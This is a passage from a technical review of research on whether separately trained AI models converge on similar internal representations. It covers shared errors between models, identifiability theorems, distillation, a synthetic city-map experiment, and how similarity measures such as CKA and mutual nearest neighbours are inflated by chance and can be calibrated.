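Kim and colleagues applied this test to two public leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second chose the same wrong option more often than random picking would predict.

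They then estimated which characteristics of a pair predict shared mistakes. On the first leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On the second, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, but the estimated rate rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that corrects for accuracy and accounts for the probabilities models assign to each option.

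Huh and colleagues expect the strongest models to converge most, because those models capture most of the structure of reality. But the strongest models also share the most errors, and a shared error is not convergence on reality. So growing similarity among strong models probably reflects both more accurate representations of the world and more shared mistakes, and a similarity score alone does not show how much comes from each.

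Later studies found similar patterns elsewhere:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems to four models. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. If the questions were equally hard and the errors independent, each model would have had to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.
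- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, the rough calculation of unknown quantities. Their errors on individual questions correlated at 0.827 on average, or about 0.64 to 0.67 after corrections for extreme values. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

Some published correlations overstate the dependence between models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so the same outcome enters every model's error. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The Fermi study is less open to this objection, because its correlations stayed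 between 0.60 and 0.69 after the researchers adjusted for how errors vary with the size of the true answer.

Shared mistakes do not prove shared training text either. The Fermi study lists similar text, features of the questions, and errors in the answer key as possible causes. A badly worded question or a tempting wrong option could mislead models with quite different training, so random choice is too lenient a baseline. An error in the answer key could make agreement on the right answer look like a shared mistake. The researchers flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible key errors, but removing those changed the models' average error by only 5.3%.

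Researchers choosing models to compare should first check how often the models make the same mistakes. A pair that does so far more often than other pairs of similar accuracy probably has a common source, even if the companies say otherwise. A low rate of shared mistakes is some evidence of independence but does not guarantee it, because two models can have a lot of training text in common that the test questions don't cover.

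### When equal outputs force equal representations

Some agreement between models follows from mathematics, whatever the concepts are. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models of a common type give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then under one further condition their final representations are the same up to a linear map, which is a transformation that can be written as a matrix, such as a rotation, a stretch or a slant.

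The theorem covers models that compute the probability of each possible next token y, given the text so far x, like this:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the model's final-layer representation of the text x, and g(y) is a vector the model learned for the token y. Their dot product is the token's score, called a logit. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens y′ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Most language models have this form.

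The proof is short. Take any two tokens, a and b, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sum cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [ p(a | x) / p(b | x) ] = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b))

If model 1 and model 2 give the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both, so

f₁(x) · (g₁(a) − g₁(b)) = f₂(x) · (g₂(a) − g₂(b))

Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If the representation has M numbers, M well-chosen pairs give enough equations to solve for all of them. The solution has the form f₁(x) = T f₂(x), where T is an invertible matrix that is the same for every text x.

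There must also be pairs of tokens whose vector differences point in M independent directions, where M is the number of dimensions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 tokens, and GPT-2 easily has enough, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 and far fewer dimensions.

Two models whose representations are equal up to a linear map can behave identically and still score badly on a measure that counts shared neighbours. Suppose that model 1 represents a text about a cat as (0, 0), one about a dog as (1, 0) and one about a car as (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of the cat text is the dog text. Model 2 is the same except that it multiplies the first number of every text's representation by 5 and divides the first number of every token vector by 5. Its dot products, and so its probabilities, are the same as model 1's. But the dog text is now at (5, 0),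 so the nearest neighbour of the cat text is the car text. Anything that can be read off model 1's representations with a weighted sum of their numbers can still be read off model 2's in the same way.

The theorem applies equally to concepts that have nothing to do with the world. Two models that learned the exact probabilities of a large collection of horoscopes, or of strings that a computer generated from arbitrary rules, would also have final representations that match up to a linear map. So when two models make the same predictions, a linear match between their final layers adds almost no evidence, because the predictions already imply it. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that Roeder and colleagues relate two learned representations to each other, not to the true variables behind the data.

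Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction on four sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each, reduced the representations to their main directions and looked for linear relations across sizes. As expected, these relations were much stronger for the last layers than for three earlier layers. However, the theorem strictly covers only models with the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions, and the GPT-2 sizes differ in the number of dimensions. Models from different laboratories usually differ in both.

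The theorem also covers only the last layer. It does not imply that models with equal outputs will agree in their middle layers, where researchers often look for features, so agreement there is potentially more informative. That agreement can still come from shared training text or a shared design.

### When the outputs are only close

No two separately trained models give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that whether nearly equal probabilities guarantee nearly equal representations depends on how the difference between the probabilities is measured. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero if the models agree exactly.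 Training a model on prediction amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the data and the model.

KL divergence gives little weight to differences among unlikely outcomes. Suppose two image classifiers are both 99.9% sure that a picture shows a cat. The first gives 0.09% to "dog" and 0.01% to "spaceship", and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.002, yet the first places cats near dogs and the second places them near spaceships, a difference that matters when asking whether they share concepts.

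Nielsen and colleagues proved this by constructing pairs of models that give each input the same most likely label but arrange their label vectors differently. Lengthening these vectors makes both models more confident, so their predictions differ only in ever smaller probabilities. In a numerical demonstration, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one representation is a linear transformation of the other and 0 when there is no linear relation, stayed at or below 0.001 throughout. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to perfect predictions on the training data and still have unrelated final representations.

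Real training runs can show a milder version. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier whose final representation had only two dimensions. In one run, the cluster for "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. Their predicted probabilities also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The example therefore shows that models with similar loss can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical outputs can. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, so the arrangement may vary less in larger models. On a simple artificial task, the researchers found that wider networks learned more similar outputs and representations.

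In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) replaced KL divergence with logit distance, which counts unlikely outcomes in full. It compares the two models' scores for all tokens after shifting each model's scores to average zero. For the two cat classifiers above, it is about 3.1. They proved that if this distance is small enough, the models' final representations must be close to a linear match, and a concept that can be read linearly from one model can be approximately read from the other.

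A small KL divergence gives such a guarantee only if no probability is too close to zero, and even then it is very weak. For the cat classifiers, whose smallest probability is 0.01%, the formula allows a squared logit distance of nearly 6,000, while the actual squared distance is about 10. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens must give many of them probabilities far below 0.01%, which makes the guarantee even weaker.

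These results matter for distillation, which usually minimises KL divergence. In one experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognise 33 classes of bird as well as attributes such as crest colour, and then trained students to copy only its probabilities for the classes. Students that minimised KL divergence classified the birds better than the teacher did. But a linear classifier recovered the attributes from their representations with accuracy only slightly above the 3% expected from guessing. Students that matched logits were somewhat worse on the classes and much better on the attributes, with one version 17 percentage points below the teacher.

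So a student can copy its teacher's answers without copying its concepts. These were small image classifiers, and a language model distilled on a huge variety of text may inherit more. Distillation need not explain every internal similarity between two models, but it gives them an obvious common source, which makes their agreement less informative.

Researchers comparing language models need to know how closely the models' outputs match, including the scores of unlikely tokens. If all the scores nearly match, a linear match between the last layers is close to a mathematical necessity. If only the top predictions match, a linear match needs another explanation, such as similar training text, the biases of the model design or the structure of the world.

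### An artificial world with a known map

With real models, these causes are almost impossible to separate, because nobody can hold the world fixed while varying the text. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a small world where this is possible. It consists of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, each identified by an arbitrary code. The models never see the coordinates, only the results of seven geometric tasks, such as finding the distance between two cities, the angle that cities form, the area of a triangle, or whether two line segments cross. A typical line of training text contains a task name, the codes of two cities and an answer such as 769.

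Park trained small transformers from scratch to predict this text. Predicting it well requires some information about where the cities are. A linear probe, which computes a quantity from a weighted sum of a representation's numbers, could recover the cities' coordinates from the models trained on most of the tasks. A model trained only on the angle task first grouped nearby cities together and then arranged them into a map, which hardly changed after about the first 15% of training.

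The tasks produced very different maps. Models trained only on distances arranged the cities in threads, those trained on angles in a curved sheet, and those trained on compass directions in separate fragments. Park compared them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two models' similarities between all pairs of inputs match. The scores varied considerably even between models that differed only in seed, and the distance models were especially unlike the rest. Almost all the models were highly accurate on their own task, the exception being line crossing, which no model could learn alone. High accuracy on one task did not lead the models to a common representation, even though their world had a single true map.

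Training on several tasks made models' representations more alike. Park trained models on two or three tasks each and compared only those with no task in common. The average CKA rose with the number of tasks and levelled off at about 0.85 in three of the four layers Park reports. Models that differed only in seed also became more alike. Line crossing became learnable alongside any other task, possibly because the companion task gave the model usable coordinates. When Park trained one model on all seven tasks, a recognisable world map appeared in the main directions of its representations without any probe.

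This is the best-controlled evidence for the argument of Huh and colleagues that more tasks leave fewer suitable representations. The single-task models had the same design, city codes and next-token objective as the multi-task models, so those common causes cannot explain why the multi-task models agreed more. Because the tasks did not overlap, the models could not have agreed by learning the same task, but they did have the layout of the cities in common.

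The experiment also favored convergence because every task is a function of the coordinates, so one compact summary of the world serves them all. Ordinary text has no clear counterpart to the coordinates, and models trained on it can agree on things like citation codes. Park describes the support for the PRH as partial because the study covers only small models of one architecture and one kind of data.

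Park then tested whether a shared map still works as a map when the world changes, by adding 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean. The new cities did not contradict anything the models had learned. Park fine-tuned the seven-task model, training it further on 100,000 examples of a single task that included Atlantis cities, along with some of the original data and a few examples of the other tasks. If the model placed the new cities on its existing map, it should have been able to use them in all seven tasks.

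After fine-tuning on angles, the model could largely use the new cities for the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Transfer also tended to be better between tasks whose single-task models had resembled each other, although the model being fine-tuned had already learned all seven tasks together. Park calls distance a divergent task, meaning that its models resembled those of the other tasks least.

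Park fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks and compared each result with the better of the two single-task results. The pairs that did markedly worse all included distance. To see why, Park trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the original cities and then used it to locate the Atlantis cities. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning included distance as when it did not, because the model had stored the new cities away from its map. When Park included Atlantis in the original training, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors.

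Park stresses that this evidence is correlational and does not know what makes a task divergent. The result means that a high similarity score between models describes how they represent what they have already learned. Two models could have almost the same map of the cities they know and still put a newly learned city in different places.

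## Measuring similarity between whole models and correcting for chance

To compare two models, researchers usually run the same inputs through both, record one layer from each, and compute a single score for how similar the two sets of vectors are. Since the raw numbers cannot be compared, they usually build a table of similarities between inputs inside each model and then compare the tables, which also works for layers with different numbers of neurons. The two measures that matter most for the PRH, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), both work this way. They can still lead to opposite conclusions about the same models. Both also give unrelated models a score above zero, and for CKA that score can be very high.

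### CKA and mKNN

Linear CKA measures the similarity of two representations within a model by their inner product, after subtracting the model's average representation from each. K(i, j) is this inner product for inputs i and j in model A, and L(i, j) is the same quantity in model B.

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² )

Each sum runs over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. If we treat each table as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Some versions replace the inner product with another measure of similarity, such as a Gaussian function of the distance between the two vectors.

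mKNN looks only at which inputs are close together. For each input i, let A(i) be the set of the k inputs closest to it in model A, and B(i) the set of the k closest in model B. Then, for n inputs,

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

If two models share, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours, their mKNN is 0.3. A third measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, then takes the rank correlation between the two models' distances.

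In the stretched-model example from the discussion of equal outputs, model 1 placed a text about a cat at (0, 0), one about a dog at (1, 0) and one about a car at (0, 2). Model 2 differed only in placing the dog text at (5, 0). Linear CKA between the two models is about 0.58. With k = 1, the cat text's nearest neighbour changes from the dog text to the car text, while the dog and car texts both keep the cat text as their nearest neighbour, so mKNN is 2/3.

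Neither score changes if we rotate one model's space or multiply all its vectors by the same constant. Stretching the space in one direction can change both scores, and it does here.

mKNN depends only on which inputs are nearest neighbours, while CKA also depends on the sizes of the distances. If one model shrinks all its large distances but keeps every distance in the same order, mKNN remains exactly 1 and CKA can fall. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that a distortion of this kind can bring CKA close to zero when the inputs vary in only a few directions. mKNN ignores most of each table, so it does not matter whether a cat is closer to a piano or to a volcano if neither is among its nearest neighbours. The order of the neighbours within the set does not matter either.

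### The experiment behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues preferred mKNN for this reason, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. They also report that their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. Choosing a measure after another has shown a weaker trend is risky, so it matters whether the trend holds up under later checks.

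The main experiment compared language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with vision models of several sizes. Some of the vision models were trained to classify labelled photographs, some to fill in hidden parts of images, some to match images with captions, and some with other methods that do not need labels. Each vision model processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia and each language model processed their captions, so the tables could be compared row by row. If the two models have similar representations and the vision model places a photograph of a lighthouse near one of a harbour, the language model should place their captions near each other too.

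For the language models, the researchers averaged the representations of all tokens in a caption. Using only the last token gave no strong signal, and prompting the model to complete a sentence about the image gave similar trends with slightly lower scores. For the vision models, they used the summary vector that each network computes for the whole image. They clipped the few unusually large values that transformers tend to produce and scaled every vector to length 1. They did not know in advance which layers would correspond, so they computed mKNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

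Language models that predicted web text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models also tended to score higher. The vision models trained on captions scored highest, and their scores fell after further training on image classification.

The highest score was the 0.16 mentioned earlier, so even the best pair had fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours in common.

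Huh and colleagues also found that language models closer to the vision model DINOv2 did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This adds little to the first result, that stronger language models are closer to vision models, because stronger models do better on most tests.

A separate comparison covered 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 image tasks were more alike than weaker models were. But most of the 78 were small networks that differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic, and one was untrained. Some of the variety among the weak models probably reflects their unusual training data.

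Most of the other measures the researchers tried on the vision models gave highly correlated results. When they compared vision models with language models, the results depended on the measure, and the trend was clearer when they considered fewer neighbours.

### Why wide layers look alike by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common, because they have wider layers (more neurons per layer) and more layers to choose from.

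A simple case shows why width matters. Suppose two models are unrelated, and each represents each of n inputs by d independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. These representations are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all directions. The inner product of a vector with itself is a sum of d squares that average 1, so it is about d. The inner product of two different vectors is a sum of d random terms that mostly cancel, so it is usually around √d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. With d = 4,096, the diagonal entries of each table are about 4,096, and the others are around ±64.

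In the numerator of CKA, each of the n diagonal entries contributes about d², and the other products roughly cancel, for a total of about nd². In the denominator, each table's sum of squares is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from everything else. The two sums are equal, so the square root of their product is just nd² + n²d. This gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

(Subtracting the average representation makes little difference when n is large.) For d = 4,096 and n = 1,024, the score is 0.8, even though the models are unrelated. The similarity tables match because each input resembles only itself in both models.

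The same arithmetic applies when the models have something in common. If their true CKA, the value that unlimited inputs would give, is 0.25, the measured score with the same width and 1,024 inputs is about 0.85, hardly more than for unrelated models. Gröger and colleagues proved that for such representations the score approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value.

Real representations are not isotropic. A few directions usually carry much of the variation, so a layer with 4,096 neurons may behave like one with far fewer. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average score after randomly re-pairing the inputs:

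chance CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1)

P_A and P_B are the participation ratios of the two tables, a measure of effective dimension. If the variation is spread evenly over 50 directions, the participation ratio is 50. In the isotropic example it is about 819, which again gives a chance CKA of 0.8. If it were 50 in both models, chance CKA would be about 0.05. A chance level of 0.8 is therefore far from typical, but the level depends on the models and has to be measured.

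Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of real vision models from the same family, which differ mainly in width, on the same 1,024 images. The score a pair had to beat to count as better than chance tended to rise with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

The mKNN score expected by chance does not depend on the models' width. If two models are unrelated, an input's ten nearest neighbours in model B are a random selection from the other 1,023 inputs, so each has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being a neighbour in model A. The expected score is therefore k / (n − 1), or about 0.01. The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found is low on a scale from 0 to 1, but about 16 times the score expected by chance.

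### Corrected versions of CKA

Most of CKA's chance score comes from comparing each input with itself. Debiased CKA corrects for this by leaving out the diagonal of each table, which holds these comparisons, and adjusting the rest. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random table of 1,024 inputs with other random tables, whose widths ranged from 10 to 250,000. Debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity at any width, while ordinary CKA scores varied with the ratio of width to number of inputs.

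Debiased CKA can instead underestimate similarity. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that a popular version can give very low scores to perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample only some of the inputs and neurons. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, which cover few neurons. It should matter less for language models, where researchers can record every neuron in a layer. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that every estimate of CKA from a finite sample is biased, and proposed a related distance that can be estimated without bias.

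Other measures have their own chance levels. In the tests by Gröger and colleagues, the mean canonical correlation between unrelated representations was highest when the width was close to the number of inputs, while RSA stayed near zero at every width. mKNN has a small, predictable chance level, but *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) notes that mKNN scores are noisy with few inputs and depend on the choice of k.

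### The best of many layer pairs

Taking the highest score over all pairs of layers inflates the result further, because some pairs will score above average by chance even if the models are unrelated. Deeper models get a larger boost because they have more pairs. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs, while two models with 12 layers each have 144.

The gain from luck alone grows slowly. Gröger and colleagues proved that the expected best score under chance is at most

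μ + C × σ × √(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores vary, M is the number of layer pairs and C is a constant. Going from 144 pairs to 768 raises the square-root term only from about 2.2 to 2.6. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is also smaller than M.

The effect on mKNN is tiny in Huh and colleagues' experiment. If we treat the inputs as independent, the chance score varies by only about 0.001 from one layer pair to the next, so the best of 768 unrelated pairs would score around 0.013. Neither width nor depth can explain a score of 0.16.

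CKA is more exposed to inflation from searching over layers, because layers differ in effective dimension and so in the score they get by chance. The search tends to favour pairs with a high chance score. Gröger and colleagues tested this on artificial models made of unrelated random layers, each eight times as wide as the number of inputs. The best CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best score still left some inflation, because the search favours pairs that still score high by chance after correction.

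### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. It compares the reported score with scores from the same models after the link between their inputs, such as the pairing of images with captions, has been broken.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the correct captions, and keep the highest. Call it T.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image gets a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
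3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Put T and all the shuffled results in order, and find the value 95% of the way up the list. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th smallest of 501 values. Call it τ.
6. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is not above τ.

Shuffling removes only the information about which caption belongs to which image. It keeps each model's width, depth and internal similarities the same. The shuffled scores are therefore what two models with exactly these layers would score by chance. Step 3 has to repeat the search over layers because the original score also came from that search.

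The rescaling in step 6 sets the chance level to zero and leaves a perfect score at 1. In the isotropic example, unrelated models scored 0.80 and models with a true CKA of 0.25 scored 0.85. If τ is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, which matches the true CKA. An mKNN score of 0.16 with a τ of 0.013 becomes about 0.15, so calibration hardly changes it.

The same procedure gives a p-value, the share of values in the whole list (including T itself) that are at least as high as T. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

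In simulations, the method declared unrelated representations similar no more than 5% of the time, the intended limit, and still detected real similarity. Its CKA results closely matched those from Murphy and colleagues' debiased version. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, which take a few seconds per pair of models on an ordinary graphics card.

The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Suppose a test set contained ten captions from each of a hundred Wikipedia articles. Two models could easily beat the shuffled scores just by distinguishing the articles, even if their representations of captions within each article were unrelated. Testing for agreement within articles would require shuffling captions only within each article.

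### What remained across 204 pairs

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs. They used the same 1,024 images and captions and the same search over layers. Layer widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. If both models had isotropic representations of the same width, chance CKA scores would be about 0.16 at the narrowest width and 0.89 at the widest.

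They ranked the language models by ability and calculated how strongly the similarity score rose with rank, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation with language ability, uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removed much of the trend in CKA but almost none of the trend in mKNN. Another measure that depends on all distances fell from 0.89 to 0.39 on a smaller set of 48 pairs. This measure is the distance between the two sets of vectors after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible.

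After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models still scored above chance on both CKA and mKNN, most with the smallest possible p-value. The two kinds of model therefore represent these inputs with a somewhat similar overall layout. Calibration did weaken the evidence that this similarity increases as models become more capable, although a correlation of 0.45 remained for linear CKA.

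Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed a real trend. The threshold τ tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair with the most real agreement. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.30, while a larger model's best score is 0.55 and its threshold is 0.45. The raw score rises, but the calibrated score falls from 0.29 to 0.18. If the higher threshold comes from a layer unrelated to the best score, the drop is misleading. Across the sizes of the first LLaMA model, calibration turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, either in the middle of the models or at the end, the calibrated trend in CKA kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

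Calibration also had a puzzling effect on debiased CKA, changing the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, and by a formula in the same paper, its chance scores for 1,024 inputs should typically lie within about 0.001 of zero for any one pair of layers. Calibration should therefore change these scores very little, even after a search over hundreds of pairs. Width does not seem to explain the drop in correlation, which is another reason not to treat the loss of the CKA trend as settled.

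This objection does not apply to the mKNN trend, because the chance level of mKNN is the same for every pair of layers and every pair of models.

### The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower hypothesis, that networks with different training data and objectives converge on the same local neighbourhoods. Capable models would increasingly place the same inputs close together, but would not converge on the overall distances between inputs. They named the hypothesis after Aristotle, Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

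They describe the Aristotelian hypothesis as a refinement of the PRH. Two models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours, so the PRH implies the Aristotelian hypothesis, but not the other way round. In the idealised world that Huh and colleagues described, learners of images and of text end up with the same table of similarities apart from a constant. CKA removes that constant by subtracting the averages, so it should be exactly 1. The theory therefore predicts agreement about the whole table, but the best evidence concerns ten neighbours per input.

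Gröger and colleagues also ran two tests of how local the agreement is. When they varied k from 10 to 100, the models shared more neighbours than expected by chance at every setting, but the increase with ability was clearest at 10 and flattened at 100. They also used a version of CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends on the exact distances between close neighbours. The raw scores were near 1 but dropped to about zero after calibration. The researchers concluded that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how near they are. However, this is a harsh test, because with so narrow a kernel each input counts as similar to almost nothing but itself, which leaves few distances to compare.

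The same pattern appeared in comparisons between language models and models trained on video. Calibrated CKA did not rise with more capable language models. mKNN did, but only for the larger video models, which suggests that a weak video model limits agreement no matter how good the language model is.

Gröger and colleagues report whether there is evidence of convergence after calibration, but do not claim to have proved it, because similarity has no true scale to check against. Their statistical guarantees also depend on the inputs being interchangeable. They see the main open question as why models would converge on neighbourhoods and not on the overall geometry. Others doubt that the agreement is only local. For example, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that it extends to larger-scale structure in the same 204 pairs.

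### From vision models to pairs of language models

All 204 pairs match a vision model with a language model, so the results do not directly show whether separately trained language models converge. The language models also date from 2022 and 2023, so the trend covers a range of ability that current models far exceed.

Two language models would probably score much higher on similarity than a language model and a vision model. They can read the same captions, so no information is lost between picture and text, and they usually share far more training text. For the same reasons, their high scores would be weaker evidence about the world.

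The same measurement problems affect comparisons between language models. Two models with 4,096 neurons per layer, compared on 1,024 sentences, could have a high CKA partly because their layers are wide, and a search over all their layers would raise it further. The shuffling test works the same way, with sentences in place of captions. Researchers can also lower the chance level by using more inputs. For isotropic representations of width 4,096, it drops from 0.8 with 1,024 inputs to about 0.04 with 100,000. A paper that publishes a CKA score therefore needs to report the number of inputs, the layer widths, how the layers were chosen, and preferably the score after shuffling.

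## What exactly the models agree on, from broad categories to fine distinctions

An mKNN score does not show which neighbours a language model and a vision model share, or why. Both models might put a photograph of a taxi near one of a bus because they group vehicles together, because the pictures come from articles about London, or because the captions are both short. Two models can also separate vehicles from animals equally well but group the vehicles differently.

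The score is also an average over inputs, and agreement can vary widely between them. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the representations of four large vision models into one common arrangement. For each of the 1,024 Wikipedia images that Huh and colleagues used, they measured how far each model's vector lay from the common position. Images on which the vision models agreed with each other produced up to twice as much agreement with language models as randomly chosen images did. The researchers left the question of what those images have in common to future work.

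### More candidates, finer distinctions

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested how fine the agreement is by enlarging the gallery, the collection searched for each query's neighbours. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries, but increased the gallery to 1 million and then 15 million image-caption pairs. They used a mid-sized DINOv2 as the vision model and OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters as the language model.

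As the number of candidates grew from 1,024 to 15 million, mKNN at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when k grew in proportion to the number of candidates (k = n/100), agreement held steady.

Measured agreement between two models can depend on the size of the gallery, the set of items searched for nearest neighbors. When the query is a car, a small gallery contains few other cars, so a vision model and a language model both return whatever is vaguely similar, often the same item. A large gallery contains many cars, so the vision model may find one photographed in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Both matches are better than before, but they lower the mKNN score, which measures how many nearest neighbors the two models share.

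Matching the ten nearest neighbours is a far stricter test in a gallery of 15 million than in one of 1,024, because ten is less than a millionth of the larger gallery but about 1% of the smaller. If k, the number of neighbours, is instead 1% of the gallery size n, each input has 150,000 neighbours in the larger gallery, and two models can share them by agreeing on little more than the general kind of thing in the picture. In the small gallery, the nearest neighbours were often not very near. For OpenLLaMA, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour (1 would mean that the vectors point the same way) was only 0.50 with 1,024 candidates, but 0.76 with a million.

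Agreement between any two models might fall as the gallery grows, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models that take the same kind of input. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA had the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of queries at every gallery size up to a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 did so for 35% to 45%. DINOv2 and CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images, agreed less than two models of one family. Across the same range of gallery sizes, agreement on the nearest neighbour fell by at most half for the same-input pairs, including this one, but by a factor of about 50 for the image-text pair.

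A score of 0.008 is still more than ten thousand times the 10 in 15 million that two unrelated models would get. Koepke and colleagues do not regard this as evidence of convergence, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They also found that most of the matches remaining in the largest galleries were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

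Choosing the best layers again for each gallery size did not remove the drop, and neither did using larger models or models from other families. Tests with 100,000 videos and 100,000 sound recordings gave the same pattern.

Huh and colleagues had reported that better language models agree more with vision models, but this trend also depended on how finely agreement was measured. With a million candidates, the trend disappeared when the comparison used only the 10 nearest neighbors of each item (k = 10), and it returned when k was 1% of the number of candidates (k = n/100).

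### Several captions per picture

Huh and colleagues' test pairs each image with one caption, but a picture can have many descriptions and a description can fit many pictures. To test the effect of this, Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 12 computer-generated images for each caption and another with 11 generated captions for each image. As they added images per caption, mKNN at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. Adding captions per image lowered it from 0.110 to 0.008.

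This drop is little evidence of a change in the models. An image's nearest neighbours are now mostly other images made from the same caption, but the language model has only one copy of each caption, so a caption's nearest neighbours are all different captions. CKA and RSA, which compare all the similarities or distances, hardly changed on the same data. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as the number of images grew. Koepke and colleagues accept that the measure is at fault here.

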